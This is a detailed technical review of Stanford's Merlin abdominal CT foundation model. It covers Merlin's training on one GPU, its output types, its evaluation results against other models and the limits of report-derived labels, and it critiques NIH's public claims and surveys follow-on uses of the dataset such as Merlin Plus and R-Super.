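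The diagnosis codes add very little. They raise the F1 score by 1.1 points, and the 95% confidence intervals with and without them overlap. They make no real difference to report matching or to five-year disease prediction, where both versions average an AUROC of about 0.76. Training on codes alone can make the model worse. After fine-tuning for five-year prediction with only a tenth of the labelled patients, the codes-only model averaged 0.62, compared with 0.68 for a model that had not been pretrained on CT scans. Blankemeier and colleagues write that the codes "may not justify the added complexity" where they are hard to get. A hospital with only scans and reports can therefore leave the codes out, unless it wants a model that predicts them.

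Starting from photographs helped more than the codes did, which is a little surprising given how little a photograph resembles a CT scan.

The group also tried randomly altering the training images, a standard way to add variety to a small dataset. This made Merlin perform worse, and stronger alterations reduced performance more than mild ones. The group suspects that the altered images no longer matched their reports. For example, mirror-flipping, one of the stronger alterations, moves the liver to the patient's left side while the report still describes it on the right.

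### A week on one graphics card

Training Merlin on 15,331 scans took about 160 hours, just under a week, on a single NVIDIA A6000, a professional graphics card (GPU) with 48 GB of memory and the kind a university department can afford. The model went through the training set 100 times in batches of 18, or about 85,000 steps of nearly seven seconds each. To fit even 18 scans into memory, the group stored many numbers at half the usual precision and recalculated intermediate results instead of keeping them.

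For comparison, Khlaut and colleagues used eight H100s, which are much more powerful cards, to train Jolia on 74,434 chest and abdominal scans.

The low computing requirements matter because hospitals are often unwilling or unable to send patient data elsewhere. A hospital that can train a model on one GPU can do so on site, using images from its own scanners and reports by its own radiologists. The 160 hours cover only one training run and exclude the many other runs needed for the comparisons above. They also exclude extracting and cleaning the data, which would probably take most hospitals far longer than a week.

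Most hospitals could train a useful model with fewer scans than Stanford used. Blankemeier and colleagues trained versions of Merlin on 1% to 100% of the data and fitted a curve, F1 = 0.458 × *D*^0.0524, where *D* is the number of scans. According to this curve, a model trained on a tenth as many scans has an F1 score about 11% lower. More data would also improve Merlin only slightly, since doubling the dataset would raise the score by less than 4%.

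The small batch is probably the main drawback of training on one GPU. With 18 scan-report pairs in a batch, the model can compare each scan with only 17 mismatched reports, and other research on contrastive training has found that larger batches help. The Merlin team suggests a larger batch as one way to improve the model.

Hospitals can also adapt the released weights. Kartika and colleagues did this with 2,124 training scans on the same type of card. Changing all the weights took about 48 GB of memory. They cut that to 28 GB with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes almost all of the original weights and trains small extra matrices alongside them. With LoRA, they trained only about 1% of the parameters.

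### What comes out

Users choose the kind of output when they start the model. In NIH's press release, Ashwin Kumar says that Merlin handled some tasks "head-on" while more complicated ones "called for additional training". The Stanford group has since released weights for those harder tasks too, so users may not need to do that training themselves.

| Output | What the group added to the main model | What a user needs |
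|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot findings | Nothing | Phrases that describe the finding and its absence |
| Phenotype codes | Nothing | Only the scan |
| Matching scans and reports | Nothing | A collection of reports or scans to search |
| Five-year disease risk | One output per disease, with fine-tuning | The extra weights |
| Organ outlines | A decoder, with training on outlined scans | The separate segmentation software |
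| Draft report | A connecting layer and a language model, with fine-tuning | The extra weights |

If a user only wants embeddings, the model can return the 2,048 numbers for each scan, which other software can then use. *XGLASS* (2026), for instance, computed these embeddings with Merlin's weights frozen and trained a small network on them to pick out the slices most worth inspecting. The whole process took about six hours on one A100 GPU.

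To check for a finding such as ascites, the software compares the scan's embedding with those of several phrases saying that ascites is present and several saying that it is absent. It then averages the similarities for each group and chooses the group with the higher average. If the similarities are 0.31 and 0.27 for the "present" phrases and 0.22 and 0.26 for the "absent" phrases, the averages are 0.29 and 0.24, so the software reports ascites. The result is not a probability, and it depends on how the phrases are worded. Khlaut and colleagues warn that rephrasing can change which of several models scores best. They suggest using many phrasings, or replacing the phrases with the average embedding of 50 real reports from patients who have the finding and the average embedding of 50 from patients who don't.

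A single layer converts the 2,048 numbers into 1,692 probabilities, one for each phenotype code. Blankemeier and colleagues reasonably count this among the tasks that need no adaptation, but it isn't zero-shot because Merlin trained on exactly these codes. Each probability estimates how likely Stanford was to record the code for the visit, which is not quite the same as whether the patient has the disease. The group evaluated only the 692 codes with more than 20 cases in the test set. The software also outputs probabilities for the other 1,000, which warrant caution because they were not evaluated.

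**Matching.** The software converts a scan and a collection of reports into numerical vectors, then ranks the reports by their similarity to the scan. It can also rank scans by their similarity to a report. A radiologist could use this to look up earlier patients with similar scans.

The group fine-tuned Merlin to predict whether a patient would be diagnosed with each of six chronic diseases, including diabetes and osteoporosis, within five years of a scan. It added one output per disease and used patients held out from the main training. Patients counted as positive if they were first diagnosed within those five years, and as negative if their records covered all five years without a diagnosis. The group excluded people who already had the disease or whose records were too short, which left only about 70 to 136 positive cases per disease for training.

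Outlining organs requires labelling every point in the scan, but the encoder's final grid cells are 48 mm wide. The group therefore added a decoder that enlarges the grid step by step to full size. At each step, the decoder also receives the more detailed output of an earlier encoder layer, which restores detail lost in the final layer. Training used 293 scans from the public TotalSegmentator dataset, with outlines of 20 organs and bones.

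To draft a report, the software keeps all 490 cells instead of averaging them. A connecting layer converts each cell into the format that the language model, RadLlama-7B, uses for words. The language model then receives the 490 converted cells, followed by an instruction to write a report for one organ system. The group trained the connecting layer and, with LoRA, about 5% of the language model's parameters.

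The released report writer probably uses RadLlama-7B too, despite the "gpt2" in its file name. *Merlin CT Report Generation*, in which the individual developer inventcures describes running the report writer on ten scans, lists that model. A company that wants to use the report writer should therefore check Llama 2's terms.

The software writes each section separately and then joins them, so the sections can contradict each other. In one draft that Blankemeier and colleagues annotated, the bile duct section attributes a slightly wide duct partly to the earlier removal of the gallbladder, but the draft then describes the gallbladder as normal.

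## What did the authors' own tests show?

Merlin scored higher than nearly every model its developers compared it with. But most of those models were weak on abdominal CT, and most of the reference answers used for scoring came from old reports and billing codes, not from a fresh reading of the scans. The results are good evidence that the training method works, but much weaker evidence of how Merlin would perform in a clinic.

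Blankemeier and colleagues tested six types of task, which they count as 752 tasks. Of these, 692 involve predicting phenotype codes, which the model does all at once. The other 60 cover 31 findings, 20 organs and bones, six chronic diseases, two ways of matching scans with reports, and report writing. The main test set had 5,137 scans from 3,667 Stanford patients.

| Task | What the group tested | Merlin | Comparison |
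|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot findings | 30 findings, with equal numbers of positive and negative scans | F1 0.741 | 0.632 for the best two-dimensional model that the group adapted to whole scans |
| Phenotype codes | 692 codes | Mean AUROC 0.812 | 0.801 for the same network trained on codes alone |
| Matching | Picking a scan's findings section out of 64 | 70% correct | 2% for BiomedCLIP |
| Five-year disease risk | Six diseases | Mean AUROC 0.757 | 0.71 for the same network without CT pretraining |
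| Draft reports | Similarity to the radiologist's findings section | RadGraph-F1 0.293 | 0.008 for RadFM |
| Organ outlines | 20 organs and bones in 34 public scans | Slightly behind with full training data, ahead with a tenth of it | nnU-Net |

### Zero-shot findings

Three radiologists helped the group choose 30 findings that vary in size and difficulty. For each finding, the group wrote phrases describing its presence or absence, searched the reports for those phrases and checked the matches by hand. It then kept equal numbers of positive and negative scans. Merlin's average F1 score was 0.741 (95% confidence interval 0.727 to 0.755).

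A program that flags every scan would score 0.667 on a balanced set like this. Merlin scores about 0.07 higher, while the best comparison model falls below that baseline at 0.632.

Balancing also hides how many false alarms Merlin could raise among ordinary patients. If its precision and sensitivity were both 0.74 on the balanced set, it would flag 26% of healthy scans. If only 5% of ordinary patients had the finding, 1,000 scans would then produce 37 correct alarms and 247 false ones. The preprint gives only F1, so the real precision and sensitivity could be quite different. Myronenko and colleagues note that Stanford reported no AUROC for these findings and did not release its exact list of balanced cases, so nobody else can run the same test.

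Merlin's lead over other designs depends heavily on the comparison method. With linear probes, two-dimensional models had F1 scores 54.7% below Merlin's, and an image-only 3D ResNet scored 36.9% below. When the group fully fine-tuned every model, those gaps shrank to 8.1% and 3.5%. A hospital with enough labelled scans to fine-tune a whole model would therefore gain much less from starting with Merlin than the headline comparisons suggest.

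Oddly, a linear probe trained on all the labelled Stanford scans scored only 0.641, ten points below Merlin with no extra training. The group attributes the gap to the match between images and text that Merlin learned in pretraining. The probe may also have needed longer training, since it went through the data only ten times at a low learning rate.

The 31st finding was spinal fracture, which the group tested on the public VerSe scans. Merlin scored 0.767, with an interval from about 0.62 to 0.87. The group used the fracture annotations to choose which part of each positive scan to give the model, but took the centre of each negative scan. A hospital could not select part of a new patient's scan this way, because it would already have to know where the fracture was.

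### Three outside hospitals

The group also ran the 30-finding test, without fine-tuning, on 37,855 abdominal scans from three other hospitals: 6,997 from an out-of-state hospital, and 25,986 and 4,872 from two in-state hospitals. The scale of this testing is one of the strongest parts of the work.

The preprint's main external F1 score is 0.647 (0.607 to 0.678), on about 7,000 scans that evidently came from the out-of-state hospital. If the group balanced this set too, a program that flagged everyone would score slightly higher, at 0.667. Merlin could still be useful there, because a cautious model that catches half the cases with 90% precision would also score about 0.64, and F1 alone can't distinguish that model from a program that flags everyone.

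Merlin did best at the outside hospital on large or obvious findings, such as fluid around the lungs, an enlarged spleen, ascites (fluid in the abdomen) or a missing gallbladder. It did worse on appendicitis, metastatic cancer, enlarged lymph nodes and free air (gas outside the bowel, often a sign of a perforation). A fast warning would matter most for findings such as appendicitis and free air.

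The hospitals differed from Stanford in several ways that could explain the drop:

- At the out-of-state hospital, 98% of scans had slices thicker than 3 mm, while almost all of Stanford's were 1 to 3 mm.
- Canon made the scanners for 96% of the scans at the larger in-state hospital. Merlin's training data included no Canon scans.
- Patients at all three hospitals were about 60 to 62 years old on average, compared with 54 at Stanford.
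- About 79% of patients in the 7,000-scan set were non-Hispanic white and 1.5% were Asian. At Stanford, the figures were 47% and 15%.

Blankemeier and colleagues also point to how radiologists at the out-of-state hospital describe normal organs in their own ways instead of following a shared template like Stanford's. Some of the drop may therefore reflect worse labels as well as the model's performance, because the group searched the outside reports for the same phrases it had written for Stanford's.

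Merlin beat the next-best model by 34.4% at the out-of-state hospital, and by 15.7% and 8.9% at the other two hospitals. The 34.4% lead is the least impressive because every comparison model at that hospital did worse than chance.

### What labels from reports can show

For the 30 findings, the tests treated the radiologist's report as the correct answer. If Merlin flagged a real gallstone that the radiologist had missed, that counted as a mistake. These tests measure agreement with past reports, so they can't show that Merlin catches things radiologists overlook.

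Reports also contain errors. In one of the preprint's examples, the radiologist's report listed the pancreas as normal even though the patient had just had a Whipple procedure, which removes part of the pancreas. The radiologist had apparently left a default line of the template unchanged.

Radiologists also disagree about which findings to report. For *GreenRFM*, Chinese radiologists reread 554 chest scans from the public CT-RATE collection that had been labeled positive, based on their reports, for hiatal hernia, in which part of the stomach slides up into the chest. By their local standards, only 188 of the 554 (34%) had a hernia worth reporting. Hiatal hernia is probably unusually subjective, but a model trained on one hospital's reports will learn that hospital's standards for what to report.

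Phrase matching also misses cases that radiologists did not describe in the expected words. A report that mentions an "enlarged liver", for instance, may get no label for hepatomegaly, the medical term for the same thing. Liu, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) found in *ORGANIC-3D* that Stanford's released label file leaves 74% of positive findings unlabelled.

The labels that do exist seem reliable. In *GreenRFM*, a language model's labels agreed closely with Stanford's, except on findings that Stanford had marked as uncertain. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.94 without those findings and 0.10 with them.

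Merlin's F1 score was therefore measured on cases whose reports contain a clear, standard phrase. These may well be easier than average, since radiologists tend to hedge about subtle findings. Fuller labels seem to make the task harder. When Liu and colleagues extracted new labels from the full reports, Merlin's AUROC in their test fell from 0.643 to 0.603.

The Stanford group used a language model, Qwen3-30B, to label the reports from the smaller in-state hospital. Such a model can recognise "enlarged liver" as hepatomegaly, but it can also misread a hedge or a mention of an old problem. The preprint describes a manual check of the Stanford labels but not of the labels from this hospital.

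### Diagnosis codes

Merlin's mean AUROC across 692 phenotype codes was 0.812 (confidence interval 0.808 to 0.816). According to the preprint's text, 258 codes scored above 0.85 and 102 above 0.9, but its results table gives 93 codes above 0.9 for the same model. NIH used 102 on both of its pages.

NIH said in a press release that Merlin outperformed "several variants of two other models" on this task. These appear to be ConvNeXt and the Swin Transformer, which the Stanford group had considered for Merlin's image encoder. Neither was designed specifically to predict diagnoses.

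A larger issue is that hospitals assign the codes to whole visits, mainly for billing, so a code can reflect blood tests, surgery or the patient's history. The most common group of codes in the test set, applied to 68% of scans, was abdominal pain, which a CT scan can't show, although it might show the cause.

Merging codes into broader phenotypes makes them even less precise. Blankemeier and colleagues give the example of a past blood clot in the lung and acute heart disease caused by the lungs, which they argue may look similar on a scan but need very different treatment.

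A model can also predict many codes from general facts about a patient. For example, only men can have an enlarged prostate, and 57% of the scans in the test set are of women. A model that could only tell men from women would rank a man with this diagnosis above every woman and tied with every other man. Its AUROC would be 0.57 + 0.43/2, or about 0.79, without any information about the size of the prostate. Age and body fat could help predict many other codes in the same way.

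The Stanford group checked whether Merlin uses the right parts of the scan. They generated altered scans that lowered the model's prediction for a condition, then looked at what had changed. The spleen was smaller in the enlarged spleen example, and there was less fluid in the example with fluid around the lung. These results are reassuring, but they are only two hand-picked examples of easily visible conditions.

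### From an AUROC of 0.81 to false alarms

The figure that NIH's public summary calls "more than 81% accuracy" is an AUROC. The example below, which is not a result from the Merlin tests, shows how different accuracy and AUROC are.

Suppose the model's scores for scans with a given code follow a bell curve, and its scores for scans without the code follow another of the same width. If *d* is the distance between their centres in standard deviations, then

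$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. An AUROC of 0.81 corresponds to *d* = 1.24.

To avoid raising an alarm on 90% of the scans without the code, the alarm threshold must be 1.28 standard deviations above the centre of their curve. That is just above the centre of the curve for scans with the code, so the model catches about 48% of the real cases.

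If 2% of patients have the condition, 1,000 scans include 20 real cases:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 20 scans with the condition | 10 | 10 |
| 980 scans without it | 98 | 882 |

Only 10 of the 108 alarms, or about 9%, are correct, and the model misses half the cases. Its accuracy is still 89%, because it classifies 892 of the 1,000 scans correctly. A program that never raised an alarm would be 98% accurate, so accuracy is a poor measure of performance on rare conditions.

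Even with an AUROC of 0.9, which Merlin exceeded only on its best codes, only one alarm in eight would be correct. At the same threshold, the model would detect 14 of the 20 cases and still raise 98 false alarms.

The preprint's figures suggest the illustration is realistic. Besides AUROC, Blankemeier and colleagues report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is roughly the average precision across all sensitivity levels. Merlin's mean AUPRC was 0.142, and the average code applied to 3.1% of scans. If the example above used 3.1% instead of 2%, 13% of alarms would be right.

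A random ranking would have an AUPRC of about 0.031. Merlin's is more than four times that, so its ranking concentrates the real cases near the top of the list. That could help decide which scans to look at first, but it is far from enough to predict a patient's diagnosis.

Rarity makes a large difference to the results, but AUROC doesn't show it. For the most common quarter of codes, the mean AUROC was 0.804 and the AUPRC was 0.290. For the rarest quarter, the AUROC was almost the same, at 0.808, but the AUPRC was 0.050. Myronenko and colleagues emphasise F1 over AUROC in their work for a similar reason.

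### Matching scans with reports

Given a scan and 64 findings sections, Merlin ranked the matching one first 70% of the time and among the top eight 97% of the time. Random guessing would score 1.6% and 12.5%. With 1,024 candidates, Merlin found the matching one more than 30% of the time.

OpenCLIP and BiomedCLIP did barely better than guessing, or no better. This is unsurprising, because the versions tested had not been trained on Stanford's scans and cut off long reports.

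Merlin was much worse at matching scans with impressions, which it had not seen in training, and picked the right one out of 64 25% of the time. The group included this test to check that Merlin wasn't relying on a shortcut such as the length of the findings section. Some drop was inevitable because impressions are shorter and leave out a lot. The result is still far above chance, which suggests that Merlin matches on medical content, though it doesn't rule out some help from the style of the findings sections.

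Merlin also performed worse at the outside hospital. The group writes that it was still five to seven times better than the comparison models there. At Stanford, it was more than 30 times better. If the other models still did little better than guessing, Merlin found the right report outside Stanford only about 10% of the time.

The test counts only the patient's own report as correct, even if another patient in the pool had the same disease, so it doesn't directly measure how well Merlin would find earlier patients with similar scans.

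### Five-year disease risk

For this task, the group fine-tuned Merlin and several simpler models on the same patients. The table shows the AUROC for each disease when the models were fine-tuned with all the training labels. The comparison model uses the same network as Merlin but was pretrained on ordinary photographs instead of CT scans.

| Disease | Positive training cases | Merlin | Comparison model |
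|---|---|---|---|
| Osteoporosis | 68 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Chronic kidney disease | 90 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 69 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Hypertension | 111 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease | 136 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Diabetes | 80 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

Merlin did better than the comparison model on five of the six diseases. On diabetes, the first example in NIH's description of this task, it scored slightly below the comparison model and also below a version of the network that started from random weights. The confidence intervals overlap, so Merlin may not actually be worse, but the test provides no evidence that its pretraining helps to predict diabetes.

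The group used 60% of the patients for training and 20% for testing, so the test set should contain only about 23 to 45 positive cases per disease. With so few, a standard formula gives a margin of error of about ±0.10 for chronic kidney disease, compared with about ±0.04 in the preprint. The published intervals are too narrow unless the test set was much larger than the stated split implies.

NIH gives Merlin's result as 75%, "versus 68% for the other model". In the preprint, the comparison model averaged 0.68 when trained on a tenth of the labels and 0.71 when trained on all of them. The *Nature* paper may contain different figures, but if NIH took its numbers from the same experiments, it compared Merlin trained on all the labels with a model trained on a tenth of them. When both models are trained on the same share of the labels, Merlin leads by about five points with all of them and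 three with a tenth.

NIH went further in its later summary, calling the result "75% accuracy" and concluding that Merlin can detect features that trained radiologists can't see. The study didn't test that conclusion, because no radiologist tried to predict these diseases from the scans. Nor did the group compare Merlin with a simple formula that uses age, sex and weight, which are all strong predictors of these diseases and leave visible traces on an abdominal scan. Without that comparison, it is hard to know whether Merlin has found new biomarkers or mostly recognises older and heavier patients.

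### Draft reports

The only comparison model for report writing was RadFM, a general medical model whose training data included some abdominal CT. The group compared each draft with the radiologist's text using four measures. BLEU and ROUGE-2 count shared words and phrases, BERTScore estimates similarity of meaning, and RadGraph-F1 measures how closely the findings and their details, such as location and severity, match.

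Merlin outscored RadFM on all four metrics, but RadFM was a weak comparison because it produced almost nothing that resembled a Stanford report. On full reports, RadFM scored 0.000 on BLEU and 0.008 on RadGraph-F1, while Merlin scored 0.102 and 0.293.

Merlin's RadGraph-F1 was 0.879 for the adrenal glands and 0.805 for the spleen, but 0.293 for muscles and bones and 0.167 for the stomach and bowel. The adrenal glands and spleen are normal in most patients, so most of their report sections follow Stanford's template. A program that always wrote "normal" might score very well on those sections, but the group didn't report such a baseline.

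This is a general weakness of text similarity as a measure. When Liu and colleagues tested models that write chest CT reports, CT-CHAT produced some of the reports most similar to the originals because it had learned the template, but its F1 score for the actual findings was only 0.173.

Blankemeier and colleagues acknowledge the drafts' main fault, which is that Merlin tends to leave out abnormalities. In one example, it correctly noted a thickened uterine lining but missed the patient's gallstones. For the patient who had had the Whipple procedure, it described the operation correctly but noted fluid around only one lung when both were affected. It also described the uterus as surgically absent, while the radiologist had reported a fibroid growing from it.

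A radiologist can check a false statement in a draft report and delete it, but to notice an omission, they have to search the scan as if there were no draft. The preprint gives only annotated examples of errors and doesn't report how often either kind occurs.

### Organ outlines

With all 293 training scans, nnU-Net's average Dice score was about 0.006 higher than Merlin's. Pretraining made little difference with this much data. The score changed by only about 0.01 whether the same network started from Merlin's weights, weights learned from photographs, or random weights.

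With a tenth of the training scans, about 29, Merlin's average was 4.7% higher than nnU-Net's. It did better on 12 of the 20 organs and bones. Its 41% lead on the prostate could account for as much as two of those 4.7 percentage points. Only some of the 34 test scans would have included a prostate. The result is encouraging for hospitals with few outlined scans, but it needs a larger test.

Merlin outlined organs almost as well as a tool designed for the job, so the word "struggled" in NIH's summary is too harsh.

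### Chest scans

Merlin's training scans included the bottom of the lungs, as abdominal scans do, and the lower thorax was one of the twelve regions into which the group split its reports for training. NIH's press release therefore isn't quite right to describe the chest as "completely absent" from the scans.

Merlin interpreted chest scans only after further training. The group froze the image encoder and trained linear probes on 57,468 chest scans from the smaller in-state hospital, almost four times as many scans as in Merlin's original training set. They then tested the probes on another 6,243 scans from the same hospital. The result shows that Merlin's embeddings contain useful information about the chest, but not how well the classifiers would work at a hospital that supplied none of their training scans.

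The comparison was reasonably fair because the group trained the same kind of probe for three models built for chest CT. Across 24 conditions, Merlin's average AUROC was 24.7% higher than CT-CLIP's and 14.0% higher than M3FM's, and it tied with CT-FM. Some conditions, including liver cysts, liver masses and fluid around the lungs, also appear on abdominal scans. Qwen again supplied the labels. Even so, tying with a good chest model is impressive for a network trained on abdominal scans.

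### NIH's broader claims

Two numbers in NIH's press release don't match the preprint. NIH says the group tested Merlin on more than 50,000 abdominal scans, but the preprint's total is 42,992 from Stanford and the three outside hospitals, or 49,235 with the chest scans. NIH also puts the number of training codes at "nearly one million", which probably comes from the 954,013 codes in the whole dataset that use ICD-9, the older of two coding systems. That count leaves out the newer ICD-10 codes and includes codes from scans that Merlin never trained on.

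NIH's broadest claim is that Merlin "exceeded or matched the specialist models across all tasks". This is defensible because Merlin was only slightly worse on organ outlines and diabetes, which could count as having "matched" them. Blankemeier and colleagues' claim that they "outperform" the single-task models on all tasks is harder to defend, since their own results show Merlin behind on both.

"Specialist" is the more misleading word, because OpenCLIP is a general model for images and text, RadFM covers many kinds of medical image, and several of the other competitors were alternative designs that the Stanford group trained itself. The clearest specialist, nnU-Net, slightly outperformed Merlin with full training data. The group acknowledges that few public models for abdominal CT were available for comparison. It did not test Merlin against radiologists reading the same scans, or against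 any of the radiology products that the FDA has already cleared.

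## How have other researchers used the dataset?

Other groups have mostly used Stanford's scans and reports to train and test their own models, often without running Merlin. They have also added outlines to the scans and compared models on the roughly 5,100 test scans. The outlines are probably the most useful result so far. The test scores are harder to interpret because teams calculate them differently and all the patients come from one hospital.

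### Outlines of organs and tumours

Stanford released a written report with each scan, but nothing showing where each finding is. Johns Hopkins University, working with Stanford, began to address this with *Merlin Plus*. Its first version outlines 44 structures, including the eight segments of the liver, the parts of the pancreas, and the main ducts and blood vessels. The university produced these outlines using models it had trained on more than 14,000 CT scans.

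The September 2026 version of *Merlin Plus* added the 1,153 tumour outlines, which cover nine organs, including the spleen, bladder and adrenal glands. Four radiologists finished them in five months by correcting a model's drafts. In a timing test on 20 scans, correcting a draft took an average of 3 minutes for small tumours, compared with 16 minutes for drawing one from scratch. For tumours over 2 cm, correcting took 18 minutes instead of 52.

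Two radiologists who outlined the same tumours disagreed about where they ended, with an average Dice score of only 0.53. A model that scores 0.4 against one radiologist's outlines may therefore be closer to expert performance than it seems.

### Learning to outline tumours from reports

The drafts came from R-Super, a training method from the same group. Outlining one tumour can take a radiologist 30 minutes, but ordinary reports already give the tumour's organ and diameter (Bassi, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Report Supervision*). R-Super uses those details to train a model that outlines tumours.

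A language model first extracts the number, size and location of the tumours from each report. A radiologist checked its output on 447 reports and found it 96% accurate. During training, R-Super penalises outlines that don't match the report.

One penalty, the Volume Loss, compares volumes. If the report gives a single diameter *d*, the expected tumour volume is that of a ball, $V_r = \pi d^3/6$. The volume the model has marked, $V_s$, is the sum of its tumour probabilities inside the organ, multiplied by the volume of one voxel. The penalty is based on

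$$\frac{|V_s - V_r|}{V_s + V_r + 500\ \text{mm}^3}$$

minus a small allowance, so that errors of up to about 10% cost nothing. For a 20 mm tumour, $V_r$ is 4,189 mm³. The penalty is 0.84 if the model marks nothing, but only 0.27 if it marks twice the right volume. This matters because tumours are small, and a model could otherwise do quite well by never marking any.

The other penalty, the Ball Loss, concerns the tumour's position. R-Super searches the organ for the place where a ball of the reported diameter contains the highest sum of the model's tumour probabilities. Training then raises the probabilities of the most likely voxels inside that ball and lowers those elsewhere. The tumour can take any shape that fits in the ball.

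Both penalties work best with an outline of the organ, which *Merlin Plus* supplies for Stanford's scans. A hospital needs reports to train the model but not to run it.

Bassi and colleagues measured what Merlin's reports add. They started with 926 outlined pancreatic tumours from PanTS, a public collection, then added 1,848 Merlin scans whose reports describe a pancreatic tumour and 1,848 whose reports don't.

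| Test scans | Measure | Outlines only | Outlines and Merlin reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | F1 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| | Sensitivity | 60% | 77% |
| | Specificity | 82% | 79% |
| Johns Hopkins, small tumours | F1 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| | Sensitivity | 86% | 93% |
| | Specificity | 98% | 98% |
| Johns Hopkins, large tumours | F1 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| | Sensitivity | 98% | 100% |
| | Specificity | 100% | 96% |

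The tumour sizes and locations in the reports seem to explain the gain at Stanford, which isn't simply due to training on more Stanford scans. Another model trained on the same scans but learned from their reports only whether a tumour was present, and its F1 at Stanford was 0.69.

The improvement was smaller at Johns Hopkins, where there was less room for it. The outlines also improved little, with the Dice score for small tumours rising from 0.31 to 0.34. The group chose each model's alarm threshold to maximise F1 on the test scans, so all these figures are somewhat optimistic.

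When trained on both reports and outlines, R-Super averaged an F1 of 0.79 for the nine tumour types in *Merlin Plus* on scans from outside Stanford. A classifier trained only on tumour labels from Merlin's reports scored 0.57. The two models differ in design as well as training data, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the new outlines. The authors also say that patents are pending on the paper's content, which a company should look into before using the method.

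The scan dates in *Merlin Plus* could support training on patients' repeat scans. *RT-Super* (2026) extends R-Super in this way, so that a model can learn from how a tumour changes. It detected tumours about as well as R-Super but outlined them considerably better when trained without tumour outlines.

### An outside test for other models

Researchers can use Merlin's dataset to test a model developed at one hospital on another hospital's patients, without negotiating for private records. Church, Maqbool and colleagues (2026) did this in *Scaling 3D Visual Grounding in Abdominal CT* with LocusCT, a model from the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Given a sentence from a report, LocusCT outlines the matching finding on the scan. The group trained it on 105,000 examples from its own hospital, made from the arrows and measurement lines that radiologists leave on scans during routine work.

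For the Stanford test, the group used a language model to find report sentences that described a finding and gave its measurements. The group randomly picked six from each of 13 categories, including appendicitis, hernia and kidney stone, 78 in total. One radiologist then graded LocusCT's outlines from 1 to 5. A 5 meant that a doctor could take measurements directly from the outline, a 4 that it needed minor edits first, and a 3 that it was in the right place but not good enough to measure.

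The mean grade was 3.65. Of the 78 outlines, 49 (62.8%) scored 4 or higher and 63 (80.8%) scored at least 3. Eleven scored 1, eight because LocusCT drew nothing and three because it marked the wrong place.

This is encouraging for a model that had never trained on Stanford's scans, but the test was small. With 78 findings, the 62.8% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, not counting how differently another radiologist might have graded. Every sentence described a finding that was there, so the test didn't measure how often LocusCT would outline something that doesn't exist.

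NV-Reason-CT, which NVIDIA built with NIH and other partners, gives written answers to questions about a scan. Myronenko and colleagues tested it on the 30 findings without training it on Merlin's scans. They asked the model whether each finding was present and balanced the positive and negative cases, which left 11,348 scan–finding pairs from 4,670 scans. Its F1 score was 0.766, compared with the 0.741 Stanford had reported for Merlin.

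That lead is weak evidence that NV-Reason-CT is better, because the two teams used different sets of balanced cases, and Myronenko and colleagues chose the wording of their question after trying several on the same test scans. When they let the model write out its reasoning before answering, its F1 was 0.753.

For report writing, they fine-tuned a copy of the model on 15,314 Stanford scans and reports, mainly so that it would follow Stanford's format. It scored 0.322 on RadGraph-F1, which compares the findings in two reports, just ahead of Jolia at 0.317. MedGemma 1.5, Google's general medical model, ranked first of the five models compared on BLEU, which counts shared wording, but fourth on RadGraph-F1, with a score of 0.032.

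### Training data for new models

Durugöl, Wang and colleagues (2026) achieved the highest published AUROC on Merlin's 30 findings with their model STAT, described in *Clinical Reports Are Not Image Captions*. They used a language model to break each report into separate findings, each with a status and, where given, a location. For example, "No pleural effusion" becomes "pleural effusion, absent". They then trained a small layer of about 650,000 weights on top of two existing models, which took about an hour on one GPU.

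Chest CT experiments by other researchers support Stanford's decision to split reports into shorter passages. AUROC was 0.615 with whole reports, 0.807 with single sentences, and 0.852 with separate findings and their status.

The table compares STAT's score on Merlin's test scans with those of several other models, including the recent VoxelFM, FlexiCT-3D-VLM and CT-IDP. VoxelFM's score comes from Myronenko and colleagues, and the others come from Durugöl and colleagues.

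| Model | AUROC | What affects the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| VoxelFM | 0.797 | Counts findings the report doesn't mention as absent |
| Merlin | 0.825 | FlexiCT's developers ran the test |
| NV-Reason-CT | 0.833 | The team chose its question on the test scans |
| FlexiCT-3D-VLM | 0.872 | Image pretraining included the test scans |
| GreenRFM | 0.874 | Developers trained it to classify findings |
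| CT-IDP | 0.897 | Covers only 22 of the 30 findings |
| STAT | 0.923 | Image pretraining included the test scans, and the training labels covered the tested findings |

STAT's score excludes any scan whose report doesn't mention the finding in question. When the group counted those findings as absent instead, the score fell from 0.923 to 0.889, which removed two thirds of its lead over FlexiCT-3D-VLM.

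Pretraining on the test images is less serious than training on the answers, because it used no reports or labels. But the encoder had already been trained on these patients' scans before it was tested, and nobody has measured how much that helped.

Many other teams use Merlin's scans as the abdominal part of a larger collection. For example, *ORGANIC3D* (2026) combines them with 22,757 chest scans, and VoxelFM's developers included them in a set of 137,107 studies from several public sources. Such papers rarely show what Merlin's scans contributed. The pancreatic tumour experiment in *Report Supervision* is more informative because it compares training with and without Merlin's scans.

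### The limits of one hospital's test set

A public test set lets researchers check each other's claims and saves each team from collecting its own patient data. But a high score on Merlin's test set may mean only that a model performs well on Stanford's scans, particularly if it was also trained on them.

Model performance can differ greatly between hospitals. *BenchX* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models that detect pancreatic tumours on 85,355 scans from six collections, including 25,393 from Merlin's dataset. None of the models had trained on these scans. The best model's highest F1 score in any patient or scan subgroup was 0.70 to 0.74 in three of the collections, but only 0.30 to 0.35 in the other three, which included Merlin's. Some of that gap may reflect how common tumours are in each collection, which affects F1. The ranking of the models also changed between collections,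 so a team that tested only at Stanford could easily choose a model that is not the best one for other hospitals.

NV-Reason-CT shows a similar gap. Its F1 was 0.766 on Merlin's scans but 0.576 on 29 abdominal findings in NIH patients, even though it had trained on other NIH patients. The two lists of findings differ, so the gap doesn't prove that Stanford's patients are easier cases, but it does show that a score on one dataset is a poor guide to performance on another.

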